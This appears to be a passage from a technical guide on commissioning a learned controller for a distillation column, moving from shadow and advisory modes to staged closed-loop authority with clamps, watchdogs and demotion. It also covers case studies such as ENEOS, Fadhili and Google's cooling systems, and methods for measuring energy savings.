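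Acaysia's checklist sets a minimum duration of two to four weeks and sensibly asks for grade changes, startups and shutdowns within that time, but a column that starts up twice a year will probably not start up during the run. If a tanker of unusual feed arrives once every six weeks on average, a four-week run has about an even chance of missing one, and the run would have to last 18 weeks for a 95% chance of including one. The exit criteria should therefore set minimum numbers of events as well as weeks. For the column, they might require at least eight weeks with the final version of the controller, ten large changes in feed rate, three unusual feeds, one startup, one shutdown and one sensor calibration.

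Waiting for the seasons to change is harder. If the shadow run covers only cooling water between 8 and 18 °C, the owner can limit the next stages to that range and have the learned controller hand over to the incumbent when the water is warmer. The learned controller can then return to shadow mode in the summer, and the team can extend the range once the log covers those temperatures too.

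## Letting operators carry out the controller's advice

In advisory mode, operators carry out some of the controller's recommendations, so the team can measure how those moves affect the column, which was impossible in shadow mode. The team still can't measure the effects of recommendations that operators chose not to follow.

### Seventy accepted recommendations out of a hundred

Suppose a learned controller recommends new steam and reflux flow setpoints for the column's existing control loops once an hour. A recommendation has worked if the tray temperatures and product purity are within their limits an hour later. Over several days, the controller makes 100 recommendations, and operators accept 70 of them, mostly in calm periods. The team could never observe the numbers in the last row of the table.

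| | Calm running | Upsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepted | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Accepted and worked | 65 | 1 | 66 |
| Refused | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Refused but would have worked | 11 | 6 | 17 |

The advice that operators accepted worked 66 times out of 70 (94%). If they had carried out all the advice, it would have worked 83% of the time overall and only 35% of the time in upsets (7 of 20). The log contains just two upsets in which operators tried the advice.

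Without assumptions about the 30 refusals, the team can only calculate limits on the success rate. It is 66% if all of the refused advice would have failed and 96% if all of it would have worked. For upsets alone, the range is 5% to 95%. Weighting the success rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs gives 86%, which is close to the truth here, but the rate for upsets depends on a single success.

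Selective use of its advice can also make a controller look worse than it is. McKinsey's *Inside a mining company's AI transformation* describes a learned model that advised staff at a copper mill in Bagdad, Arizona, in 2018. Many of the recommendations they followed brought little or no gain. The model also kept recommending a faster feed, which staff resisted because it would shrink the ore stockpile below their customary minimum. When they tried it, copper production immediately rose by 5%. This account comes from a consultancy that worked on the project, and the mine increased its blasting and crushing at the same time. Even so, the most valuable advice was clearly among the advice staff had been refusing.

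Laboratory results are mixed on whether people refuse more advice in difficult conditions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that people in a simulated ship-collision task followed an aid's advice less often on harder problems, where the aid was also less reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people sought an aid's help more often in difficult tasks. A plant therefore has to measure operators' acceptance of advice separately for each operating condition.

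### What to log

The team needs a record of every recommendation, including those that nobody acted on.

| Record | Example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and software version | Steam flow from 2.00 to 1.94 tonnes an hour, at 14:05, version 3.2 | Links each result to one controller |
| Operating condition | "Feed change", assigned by a fixed rule | Nobody can relabel a bad hour as an upset afterwards |
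| Decision | Accepted, altered, refused or not seen | An unseen prompt is not a refusal |
| Action | 1.97 tonnes an hour, entered by the operator | A half-followed recommendation tests a different move |
| Delay | 11 minutes | The column may have changed in the meantime |
| Reason for refusal or change | "Reflux pump due for maintenance at 15:00" | Reveals information that the controller lacks |
| Outcome | Temperatures, purity and steam use over the next two hours | Allows a comparison with other periods |

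The record of the operator's decision on each recommendation should come from the setpoint changes in the DCS log as well as from a button on the screen. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, report that participants in an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant often forgot the button for acknowledging the advice, and several did not notice the advice at first. CISA advises giving AI systems their own identity in logs, separate from any user's. In advisory mode, the DCS records the operator as the source of every move, so each entry also needs the number of the recommendation behind it.

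An operator's written reasons for rejecting a recommendation are useful even when the operator is wrong. At the copper mill, metallurgists typed notes whenever they rejected a setting, and the project team reviewed the notes daily. By examining questionable recommendations, the team found flaws in the model's logic and faulty instrument data.

### Comparing hours with and without advice

A 94% success rate doesn't measure the benefit of the advice, because a calm column usually stays within its limits anyway. To measure the benefit, the team needs comparable periods without advice. It can divide the trial into four-hour blocks and have the software log its recommendations in every block but hide them from operators in a random half. The comparison has to include every block in which advice was visible, even if operators refused it, because leaving out the refusals would bias the results toward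 conditions in which operators chose to follow the advice.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) used a similar control group in a hiring experiment with 1,083 participants. People made about 70% of decisions correctly without recommendations and about 76% when they saw an algorithm's predictions. The paper also reports that participants frequently overrode the algorithm and were right to do so, which is another reason not to treat refusals as random.

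Suppose 10% of the column's blocks without advice produce off-specification product, and 5% of those with advice do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 430 blocks of each kind, or nearly five months. If operators followed the advice in 70% of the blocks that showed it, following it lowered the off-specification rate in those blocks by 5/0.7, or about 7 percentage points, provided that advice they refused did not affect what they did. This estimate applies only to the kinds of advice that operators accept.

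Two effects can distort the comparison. The column's compositions take hours to settle, so the team should discard the first part of each block. Operators may also learn the controller's habits. Staff at the copper mill began to guess the next recommendation and apply it early, as a kind of competition. If operators on the column did this, results would also improve in the blocks where the advice was hidden, and the advice would appear less useful than it was.

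Random blocks won't include enough upsets, so for the 18 refused recommendations in the example, the team can start the simulator from the state logged for each one and run both the controller's move and the operator's. The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator is for that upset.

### Operators who follow wrong advice

An operator can protect the column from a bad recommendation only by checking it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, either by hand or with one of three diagnostic aids. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but the students relied on them without checking them enough. In two earlier studies of the same kind, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly because they had not looked at every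 reading that would have contradicted it.

If one recommendation in 500 were harmful and the controller made 48 a day, the operators would see a harmful one about every ten days. At those laboratory rates, they would carry one out every two to seven weeks. Plant operators know their equipment far better than the students knew theirs, so the real rate may be lower. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence of complacency in experts as well as novices. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) note in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* that people sometimes rely too heavily on an aid that has worked well for a long time. A trouble-free advisory trial could therefore make operators less likely to catch the controller's first serious mistake.

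Manzey and colleagues report that participants were more likely to accept an aid's advice without checking it if they had never seen the aid fail. A plant can therefore insert wrong recommendations in the operator training simulator, such as increasing steam when the column is flooding, and record how many each operator catches. It should not do this on the live column.

### Workload, crews and practice

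If a recommendation appears every five minutes and takes two minutes to check, an operator spends nearly five hours of a 12-hour shift checking 144 recommendations. With one every half hour, the interval that McKinsey's *An AI power play* describes at a power plant, checking takes 48 minutes per shift. The copper mill's model began with one set of recommendations per shift and later issued one every three hours. A well-designed controller for the column would recommend only changes large enough to matter.

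The formaldehyde experiment in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how advice affects control-room work. It divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with different kinds of support. The clearest comparison is between two groups, each with 21 analysed participants, that had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but differed in whether they also had AI advice. With advice, participants reacted and recovered faster from a failed pressure controller and from a lost nitrogen supply. In the third scenario, a cooling fault with a flood of alarms, the only significant difference was that the group with advice acknowledged more alarms. The advice therefore helped least in the scenario where operators most needed it, although groups of 21 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit there.

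*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) covers 47 participants from the same simulator. Those with advice reacted faster and had a lower task load, but recovery was nearly the same in both groups. Situational awareness was higher with advice according to the abstract but lower according to the results section, so the study doesn't establish how advice affected it. The analysis also assumes that the AI's suggested value was optimal and measures human error as distance from it, which in a plant trial would count every justified refusal as an operator error.

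Eye tracking in this study showed that some participants followed only the AI panel, some used only the written procedures, and others checked one against the other. Shift crews probably differ in similar ways, so an average acceptance rate of 70% could combine a crew that accepts everything with one that accepts very little. The team should compare crews within the same operating condition, because the night crew may handle more feed changes. A crew that often rejects the advice may be right to do so. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, cites a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the recommendations.

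Loss of practice is harder to measure, and the closest evidence comes from other occupations. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that people in simulated air traffic control were slower to resolve conflicts the automation missed when it normally did more of the task. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that trainees kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. Operators in advisory mode still enter every move, so the skill at risk is deciding which move to make. The random blocks without advice also help preserve this skill, because they give every crew regular practice.

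### When manual entry changes the test

In an advisory trial, the controller acts on the plant more slowly than it will in closed loop. In the earlier gain example, the temperature settled when each move took full effect before the next, but swung more and more widely when the controller ignored the dead time. An operator who enters one move an hour gives each move time to take full effect, so a controller that is unstable at its intended speed would pass the trial.

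Delay can also make good advice look bad. A recommendation to add steam may be correct at 14:05 and wrong at 14:25, after the feed has changed. Each recommendation should therefore expire after a set time, and the team should report results separately for those that operators entered promptly and those they entered late. A ten-minute delay is 1.4% of a 12-hour interval between recommendations, but a third of a half-hour interval.

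Operators would have to enter 720 moves in a 12-hour shift to carry out the advice of the controller that acts on the steam valve once a minute. They could instead put the loop in manual and try a sample of single moves, which would check the moves' direction and size. Evidence about timing would have to come from hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests and then from closed-loop operation with narrow authority.

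### When to keep the operator in between

Some companies treat advice as a temporary stage. ENEOS had people enter its controller's outputs by hand for six months, and Google first used its data-centre cooling software to advise operators, then gave it direct control. Others, such as Evonik with COMPAS, normally have operators carry out the advice.

Having operators carry out the controller's advice permanently makes sense when decisions are hours apart, so that entering them by hand takes little effort, and when operators regularly know things the sensors don't measure, such as planned maintenance. It is also the better choice if the team can't test the controller in the conditions where its advice matters most. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and putting recommendations from more passive systems through the plant's existing change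 procedures. For hourly setpoint changes, the plant would probably have to approve a range of moves in advance instead of reviewing each one.

An operator who accepts 99% of the controller's advice within seconds provides little protection. The plant then has the risks of closed-loop control along with slower responses, and its managers should either restore proper checking or test the controller for closed-loop use.

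### Conditions for leaving the advisory stage

Suppliers have not agreed on a pass mark for this stage, as Imubit acknowledges. Some published evidence is very thin. For example, Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* quotes a project member who considers the system's real-time usability validated because operators had acted on "at least two" of its alerts.

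A high acceptance rate isn't enough either. Metallurgists at the copper mill eventually accepted more than 80% of the recommendations, but the team had been revising the model in response to their objections, so the rise reflects both better advice and advice closer to what the metallurgists already believed. Low acceptance may only mean that operators aren't yet used to the system. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a sponsored article, reports that most operators at first overrode the advice of conventional advanced control.

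These criteria are illustrative, for the controller that recommends setpoints.

| Criterion | Condition for leaving advisory mode |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Reported for each operating condition and crew, with at least 20 recommendations carried out unchanged in every condition where the controller will have authority |
| Refusals | Every one has a reason, and a process engineer has reviewed it; the team has repeated the tests after any correction to the controller |
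| Limits | No recommendation, accepted or refused, that would have taken the column outside its limits |
| Effect | Product quality and steam use at least as good in blocks with advice as in blocks without it |
| Checking | Each operator catches at least nine of ten planted errors on the training simulator |
| Taking over | Each operator has taken control in three simulated upsets and kept the column within its limits |

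The limits criterion must apply to the controller's recommendations before they are filtered or adjusted. Power Magazine describes a system for power plants that filters or adjusts its advice to respect fixed bounds on temperatures, oxygen and rates of change. That is a good precaution, but it means operators never see how often the underlying model's output is unacceptable. When operators refuse advice that is within the fixed bounds, the team has to judge its likely effect with a simulator, preferably one that the controller was not trained on.

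Twenty successes in a row are modest evidence, since the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If operators have carried out only two recommendations during cooling-water upsets, the team should not give the controller authority during those upsets, however well it performed in steady operation.

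## Giving the controller closed-loop authority in steps

In closed-loop mode, fixed limits in the DCS have to stop the bad moves an operator would have refused. The plant can keep early mistakes small by giving the controller very little authority at first and expanding it only when the controller has met written conditions.

### Approval and hazard review

Plants that handle hazardous chemicals generally need formal approval before they alter a process, under a procedure called management of change. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule, which J. J. Keller reproduces, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except for "replacements in kind". Before any change, the owner must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the new operating procedures, the time period and who must authorise it. The safety magazine ISHN lists the same items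 in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule, which also requires the owner to inform and train affected employees.

A learned controller that takes over from a PID loop is hardly a replacement in kind. The technical basis for approving the change would be the results from the earlier stages. The time period is more than a formality, because an approval that expires after eight weeks forces somebody to decide whether the trial should continue. One approval can cover the whole sequence of steps if it states the limits for each step and names the person who signs off the move to the next.

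In the hazard review, the team checks whether each safeguard in the updated HAZOP still works when the learned controller fails, or when a sensor it shares with an alarm fails. The limits can come from existing plant documents, because OSHA, the American workplace regulator, requires written safe upper and lower limits for items such as temperatures, pressures and flows. In Japan, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* describes an update that clarifies how an AI assessment relates to a HAZOP.

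### One valve, a narrow range and a day shift

The table shows a possible sequence for the column, with illustrative numbers. If the controller misses a hard criterion at any step, it returns to shadow mode.

| Step | Authority | Staffing | Evidence needed to advance | Trigger to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steam valve, 45–55% open, 1 point a minute | Weekday day shifts, with a project engineer in the control room | 15 shifts with five feed changes; every operator has switched the controller off and on again | Pressure reaches 1.7 bar: back to shadow mode |
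| 2 | The same | Nights and weekends too, with an engineer on call | Six weeks, with an explanation for every automatic switch-off | Two unexplained switch-offs in a week: back to step 1 |
| 3 | Steam valve, 40–60%, 2 points a minute | Day shifts for two weeks, then all shifts | Six weeks with ten large feed changes; valve travel within its limit | Valve cycles between its limits: back to step 2 |
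| 4 | Steam valve, 30–70%, 3 points a minute | As in step 3 | Eight weeks that meet every line of the criteria sheet | A missed performance criterion: back to step 3 |
| 5 | Reflux valve added, within 5 points of its normal position; steam valve back to 40–60% | Day shifts with an engineer, then all shifts | The evidence from steps 1 to 3, for both valves together | Top and bottom temperatures start to swing: reflux returns to its old loop |

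Any operator should be able to move the controller back a step, while moving it forward needs a signature.

Narrow limits can also hide instability. An unstable controller confined to 5 points either side of normal can move the tray temperature by only about 1.25 °C, so its swings stop growing and look like a small, harmless cycle. The same controller would swing four times as far under the limits of step 4. The team should therefore treat steady cycling between the limits as instability, even if the temperature stays within its criterion.

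With a rate limit of 1 point a minute, a 4-point move takes four minutes, and a controller trained without this delay may keep commanding further movement. Before each step, the team should repeat the simulator tests with that step's exact limits. If the policy was trained to move both valves, the team should also test it with the old loop controlling the reflux, because the column responds differently in that arrangement.

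In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou describe commissioning an MPC controller as switching it on, watching it and adjusting its tuning as needed. If the steam valve moves too much, an engineer can change a weight. A trained policy usually has no such setting, so the team has to tighten the policy's limits or retrain it, which has to be done in the simulator.

### Protection outside the learned part

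The protective functions should run in the DCS or in separate hardware, because a fault in the learned controller's computer could disable any that run on it. A clamp holds each command within a fixed range, and a rate limit restricts how fast the command can change. Neither can detect a command that has frozen at a reasonable value, such as 50%, while the feed changes.

A watchdog timer covers most of those cases. The learned controller adds one to a counter after every calculation, and the DCS switches to the fallback if the counter has not changed for, say, two minutes. The program that calculates the moves has to update the counter, because a communications program can keep updating it and sending the last command long after the policy has crashed.

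Automatic demotion takes the controller out of closed-loop mode when a measurement passes a limit, an input becomes invalid or the plant leaves the conditions that the tests covered. The last of these is hard to detect. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes a design by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks in which the AI's output goes straight to the plant. The AI has to indicate when the plant is outside the range it was trained on, and the developers have to limit how often it wrongly reports that the plant is inside that range. A simple check on feed rate, feed composition and cooling-water temperature is a useful addition because engineers can test it like any other DCS logic.

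Demotion can also be too sensitive. Darby and colleagues note that MPC software commonly switches itself off when it cannot balance a level, so a spike in a measurement can trigger a shutoff. Requiring three bad readings in a row prevents many false demotions, but with one reading a minute it also delays the real ones by two minutes.

The operator's off-switch should work even when the learned controller's computer or network is dead, which is simple if the switch makes the DCS ignore the controller's commands. Existing alarms and interlocks stay as they were, even if the new controller runs closer to an alarm limit and sets off the alarm more often. Moving the limit would remove a protection just when the plant has added a new source of faults.

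### A steam command stuck at fully open

Suppose the column runs at 1.5 bar with the steam valve at 50%. Each extra percentage point of opening eventually raises the pressure by 0.0125 bar, and 63% of any change appears within ten minutes. A software fault leaves the learned controller's command stuck at 100%, and the watchdog does not detect it because the counter is still running. The fallback should take over at 1.7 bar, and the interlock shuts off the steam at 1.8 bar.

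| Limits in the DCS | Valve position | Time to 1.7 bar | Time to 1.8 bar | Final pressure if nothing intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% at once | 3.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 2.13 bar |
| 3 points a minute, no clamp | 100% after 17 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.13 bar |
| 3 points a minute, clamp at 70% | 70% after 7 minutes | 19.6 minutes | Never | 1.75 bar |
| 1 point a minute, clamp at 55% | 55% after 5 minutes | Never | Never | 1.56 bar |

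The rate limit only slows the rise in pressure, while the clamp determines how high the pressure can go. The 70% clamp is adequate only on a normal day. If warm cooling water has already raised the pressure to 1.6 bar, and the steam has 50% more effect than the model predicts, the final pressure would be 1.6 + 20 × 0.01875 = 1.98 bar. The interlock would have to act after about 11 minutes.

The same figures give the widest safe clamp for the first step. Pressure stays below 1.7 bar in the bad case only if the valve opens by less than (1.7 − 1.6)/0.01875, or about 5.3 points, so step 1 stops at 55%. From step 3 onwards, the plant also depends on the fallback.

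A bumpless switch to the old PID loop is right for most handovers, but when high pressure triggers the demotion, a fixed sequence that cuts the steam immediately is safer. In the bad case with the clamp at 70%, the pressure passes 1.7 bar after 6.6 minutes and would reach 1.8 bar about 4.5 minutes later. A bumpless switch would leave the valve at 70% and let the PID loop close it gradually.

The clamp protects the product less than it protects the column. A command stuck at zero would take the valve down to 45% in step 1, cooling the tray by about 1.25 °C, and to 30% in step 4, cooling it by 5 °C. Neither temperature drop would endanger the column, but either could put the bottom product off specification.

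### Bounded setpoint changes on a simulated gas platform

Small steps are not enough, as a design for offshore gas compression shows. *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform that separates carbon dioxide from natural gas and compresses both. The learned controller makes bounded changes to four pressure setpoints and one flow target, while the existing PI loops (PID without the derivative term) move the valves. The protection against surge, a damaging reversal of flow in a compressor, is unchanged.

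When the incoming gas suddenly increased by 20 kg a second, this arrangement's total tracking error was 54% lower than that of the PI loops with fixed setpoints. But the compressors exceeded their temperature limits 80 to 90% more often than under the MPC used for comparison, and the total size of the violations was about 40% larger. The training penalised high temperatures but did not forbid them. Bounding each change limits how fast the setpoints move, like the rate limit in the stuck-valve example, but many permitted changes together can still overheat a compressor.

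The test may also have been harder than Torraca Neto and colleagues intended. They describe training runs of 300 simulated seconds and a disturbance at 400 seconds, so the controller may never have encountered it in training. They conclude that a real platform would need hard constraints or a filter on the controller's actions. Their results support that conclusion, but come from one disturbance on a simplified model.

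### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

The best-known case of a learned controller moving valves in a chemical plant is on a butadiene column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a business that the chemical company JSR owned until April 2022. Accounts of the trial come from the owner, the controller's supplier Yokogawa, and coverage that Yokogawa sponsored or one of its vice-presidents wrote. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the trial.

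Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID loops nor advanced control had achieved this. ENEOS deliberately chose a task that still needed people and left the working loops alone.

The project began in August 2020. The team built a dynamic simulator of the plant, and the controller learned on it in about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing. Yokogawa (2022) reports that in the engineering review that followed, engineers checked what the controller did on data from past problems and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions on live data. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further.

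The Japanese ministries' March 2021 summary still described the ENEOS system as advisory, with its output restricted to the equipment's safe operating range. For six months, operators manually entered the settings they accepted. They were already adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, so manual entry probably slowed the controller much less than it would on a loop that acts every minute. This made the advisory stage unusually good preparation for closed-loop control.

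To pass ENEOS's test, the AI had to stay in full control for at least 30 days before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The controller ran the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Control Global reports that operators never took over and that no product was off-specification. Rule-based limits constrained the controller, the alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to normal DCS control. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

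Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The announcements leave this out. The operators evidently did not feel free to stop the controller without asking. Requiring uninterrupted running to pass the test discourages people from stopping it, so the absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it appears. A better criterion would permit takeovers and require an explanation for each.

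After the shutdown, the companies continued the trial for almost a year, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller remained stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that it cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. Whether that saving is proved is a separate question.

The announcement also says the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the announcement's claim is wrong.

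By September 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Control Global. This is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a real column for years with conventional protection in place. It is weaker evidence about any one version, because the record covers at least two if it includes the 35-day run, and the plant's staff were working on another. The companies have not published how often the controller was out of service or constrained by the rule-based limits, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success is due to the policy.

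### Three phases at Fadhili

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam so it can be reused. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system with its safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core process.

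Adding sections one at a time makes faults easier to trace, but each new controller changes the process that the earlier ones control. A team therefore has to repeat some tests on the first section after the second goes live. The announcement does not give the length of the phases or the conditions for moving between them.

Initial results show that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had already exceeded expectations, although the detailed evaluation was still under way. Fadhili is evidence that the operator of a large plant was willing to give learned controllers this authority, but until the evaluation is complete, it is only weak evidence of how well they perform.

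### Google's cooling systems

Google had earlier followed the same sequence at its data centres, where mistakes were less dangerous. From 2016, software recommended cooling settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out, and asked whether the software could act by itself. By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly, with a new set of actions every five minutes.

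Google's system discards actions about which its predictions are uncertain. It checks the rest against the operators' safety constraints, and the local control system checks them again on arrival. A violation triggers a smooth, automatic transfer to a neutral state, with conventional rules as the backup, and operators can take over at any time. Google also deliberately began with a narrow operating range, accepted smaller savings as a result, and planned to widen the range later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have been predictive control, but the protective layers would be equally useful in either case.

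Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a successor in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They and the building-controls company Trane tested it for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use building. The existing rule-based controller ran each plant by default and accepted the learned controller's settings only after an operator flipped a switch. It took back control automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. After a manual switch-off, Trane had to flip the switch again to re-enable the learned controller.

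The learned controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee only that it would meet the action constraints, because meeting the others depended on its predictions. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left it with no permitted action. In other cases, they ruled out actions that the rule-based controller was taking. The team worked with Trane to relax them. This was reasonable, but relaxing a constraint widens the controller's authority, so a chemical plant should require the same approval for it as for any other step.

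The two controllers alternated daily, which made the energy comparison fairer and exercised the fallback dozens of times. Luo and colleagues left the two hours after each handover out of the comparison so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's result. A team testing the fallback should look at those hours most closely.

The controller retrained every day and used 5% of its decisions to try promising but uncertain actions, which is about 14 experiments a day on a working cooling plant. This helped it learn, and the measured savings were 9% on the campus and 13% at the other site, but the approach would not suit the example column. Because of the daily retraining, the months of operation tested a long series of slightly different controllers. Those months are better evidence for the constraints and the switch, which stayed in place throughout, than for any single policy.

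### Halted and reversed commissioning

Very few published cases describe a plant halting commissioning or withdrawing authority from a learned controller. The closest are the trials by Luo and colleagues, who mention an August pause at one site, without giving the reason, and occasions when the system "kicked out" the learned controller. They don't report how often this happened, but some of these occasions led them to faults in the data. The accounts of ENEOS, Fadhili and Google's data centres describe no withdrawal of authority.

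Some trials of learned controllers have probably failed. Darby and colleagues report that some companies consistently succeed with conventional MPC and others do not, and Honeywell once found up to 30% of such controllers out of use. Learned controllers are newer and harder to inspect. A supplier has little reason to announce a failed trial, and an owner may not want to discuss one with customers or regulators.

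Announcements can also make an early trial sound finished. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), a Honeywell executive says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same article calls the work at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi a proof of concept and says further demonstration will follow.

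An owner negotiating with a supplier can ask for the demotion log from an earlier site. For each demotion, it should give the date, the trigger, the limits in force and what the team changed before restoring control. A log with twenty explained demotions is more reassuring than an empty one because it shows that the protection works and that somebody was reading the results.

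## Deciding whether the controller has passed and when to test it again

After some weeks in closed loop, the team can check most of the criteria on the column's sheet from the logs. The steam saving is harder to check because it depends on how much steam the incumbent would have used over the same weeks, with the same feed and weather. Nobody can measure that, since the incumbent was not running the column.

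### Estimating what the incumbent would have used

The simplest method compares steam per tonne of feed before and after the switch, but a change in feed rate can distort the result. Suppose the column needs 0.5 tonnes of steam an hour whatever the feed rate, plus 0.15 tonnes for each tonne of feed. At 10 tonnes of feed an hour, the incumbent uses 2.0 tonnes of steam, or 200 kg per tonne of feed. If the feed rises to 12 tonnes an hour during the trial, the incumbent would use 2.3 tonnes, or 192 kg per tonne. A learned controller that saved no steam would therefore meet the sheet's limit of 194 kg.

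A regression baseline corrects for this. An engineer fits a formula for steam use to data from the incumbent's time, with inputs such as feed rate, feed composition and outdoor temperature. The formula then predicts the incumbent's use under the conditions of the trial:

saving = Σ (predicted use − measured use)

ASHRAE's Guideline 14, *Measurement and Verification of Energy, Demand, and Water Savings* (2025), gives procedures for calculating savings in buildings from metered use before and after a project. A baseline can correct only for the influences it includes, and it becomes unreliable when conditions during the trial fall outside the range of the data used to build it.

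Alternating the two controllers avoids much of this difficulty, because both then run with the same fouling, the same meters and similar weather. Luo and colleagues switched controllers daily and grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They compared the controllers only within each group, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The measured savings still grew during the trial. They suggest better learning, software fixes and more favourable autumn weather as explanations, but the effects of these can't be separated in the data.

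A distillation column needs longer blocks than a cooling plant because its compositions take hours to settle. Blocks of two days per controller, with the first eight hours of each left out, might be reasonable. Some plants can't tolerate that many handovers and have to rely on a regression baseline.

### How a false gain arises

Maintenance can make a controller look more effective than it is. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller's efficiency rises as soon as its heat exchangers are cleaned, and that recalibrating sensors can shift their readings abruptly. If a trial begins just after a turnaround, which is a long planned shutdown for maintenance, a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of the maintenance as well as those of the controller. The 40% steam saving at ENEOS Materials should be checked for this, because the trial ran on both sides of a maintenance shutdown. An owner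 would want to know when the plant collected the manual-control figures, and with what feed and outdoor temperature.

A badly run comparison period has the same effect. In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024), the software developer Filip Jorissen says that "the main driver of savings is how bad the original control was". The paper also describes a Californian office building where model predictive control cut the energy use of rooftop air-conditioning units by about 40% over 31 days of mild weather. The building's engineers later programmed simple schedules that imitated the controller and achieved much of the saving. The 40% saving was probably real, but much of it did not require advanced control.

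A controller can also save energy on the equipment being measured while increasing the energy use of other equipment. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a building during five cold days, with an advanced controller in one of its two zones. Heating that zone cost $1.83 less. But the zone was cooler, so it drew heat from the other one, which cost $1.21 more to heat. The building saved only $0.62. Similarly, if a column's hot vapour also heats a neighbouring unit, boiling less saves steam but may increase the fuel burned in that unit, so the comparison has to include meters on both.

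These weaknesses are common in published trials. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling and judged that 71% of the trials used methods that may give unreliable results. Of the 198 tests with a stated length, 82 lasted less than a week, and only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27% when the controller ran part of the building and 13% when it ran all of it. The two averages come from different buildings, so heat from neighbouring rooms may not explain the whole gap. Savings also tended to be higher when researchers compared a real controller with a simulated incumbent. This is a good reason not to use the column's simulator as the baseline.

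### How long the trial has to last

Even a good baseline misses each day's use by some amount, so a few lucky days can look like a saving. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017) gives Guideline 14's formula for the uncertainty as a fraction of the saving:

ΔE/E = t × 1.26 × CV × √[(n/n′) × (1 + 2/n′) / m] / F

Here CV is the baseline's typical daily error as a share of average daily use, n is the number of days in the baseline, m is the number of days in the trial, and F is the saving as a fraction of the incumbent's use. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is about 1 for 68% and 1.96 for 95%. The factor 1.26 is an approximation that replaces a longer matrix calculation. The remaining term, n′, is the number of independent days that would carry as much information as the n real ones:

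n′ = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one day's error and the next day's.

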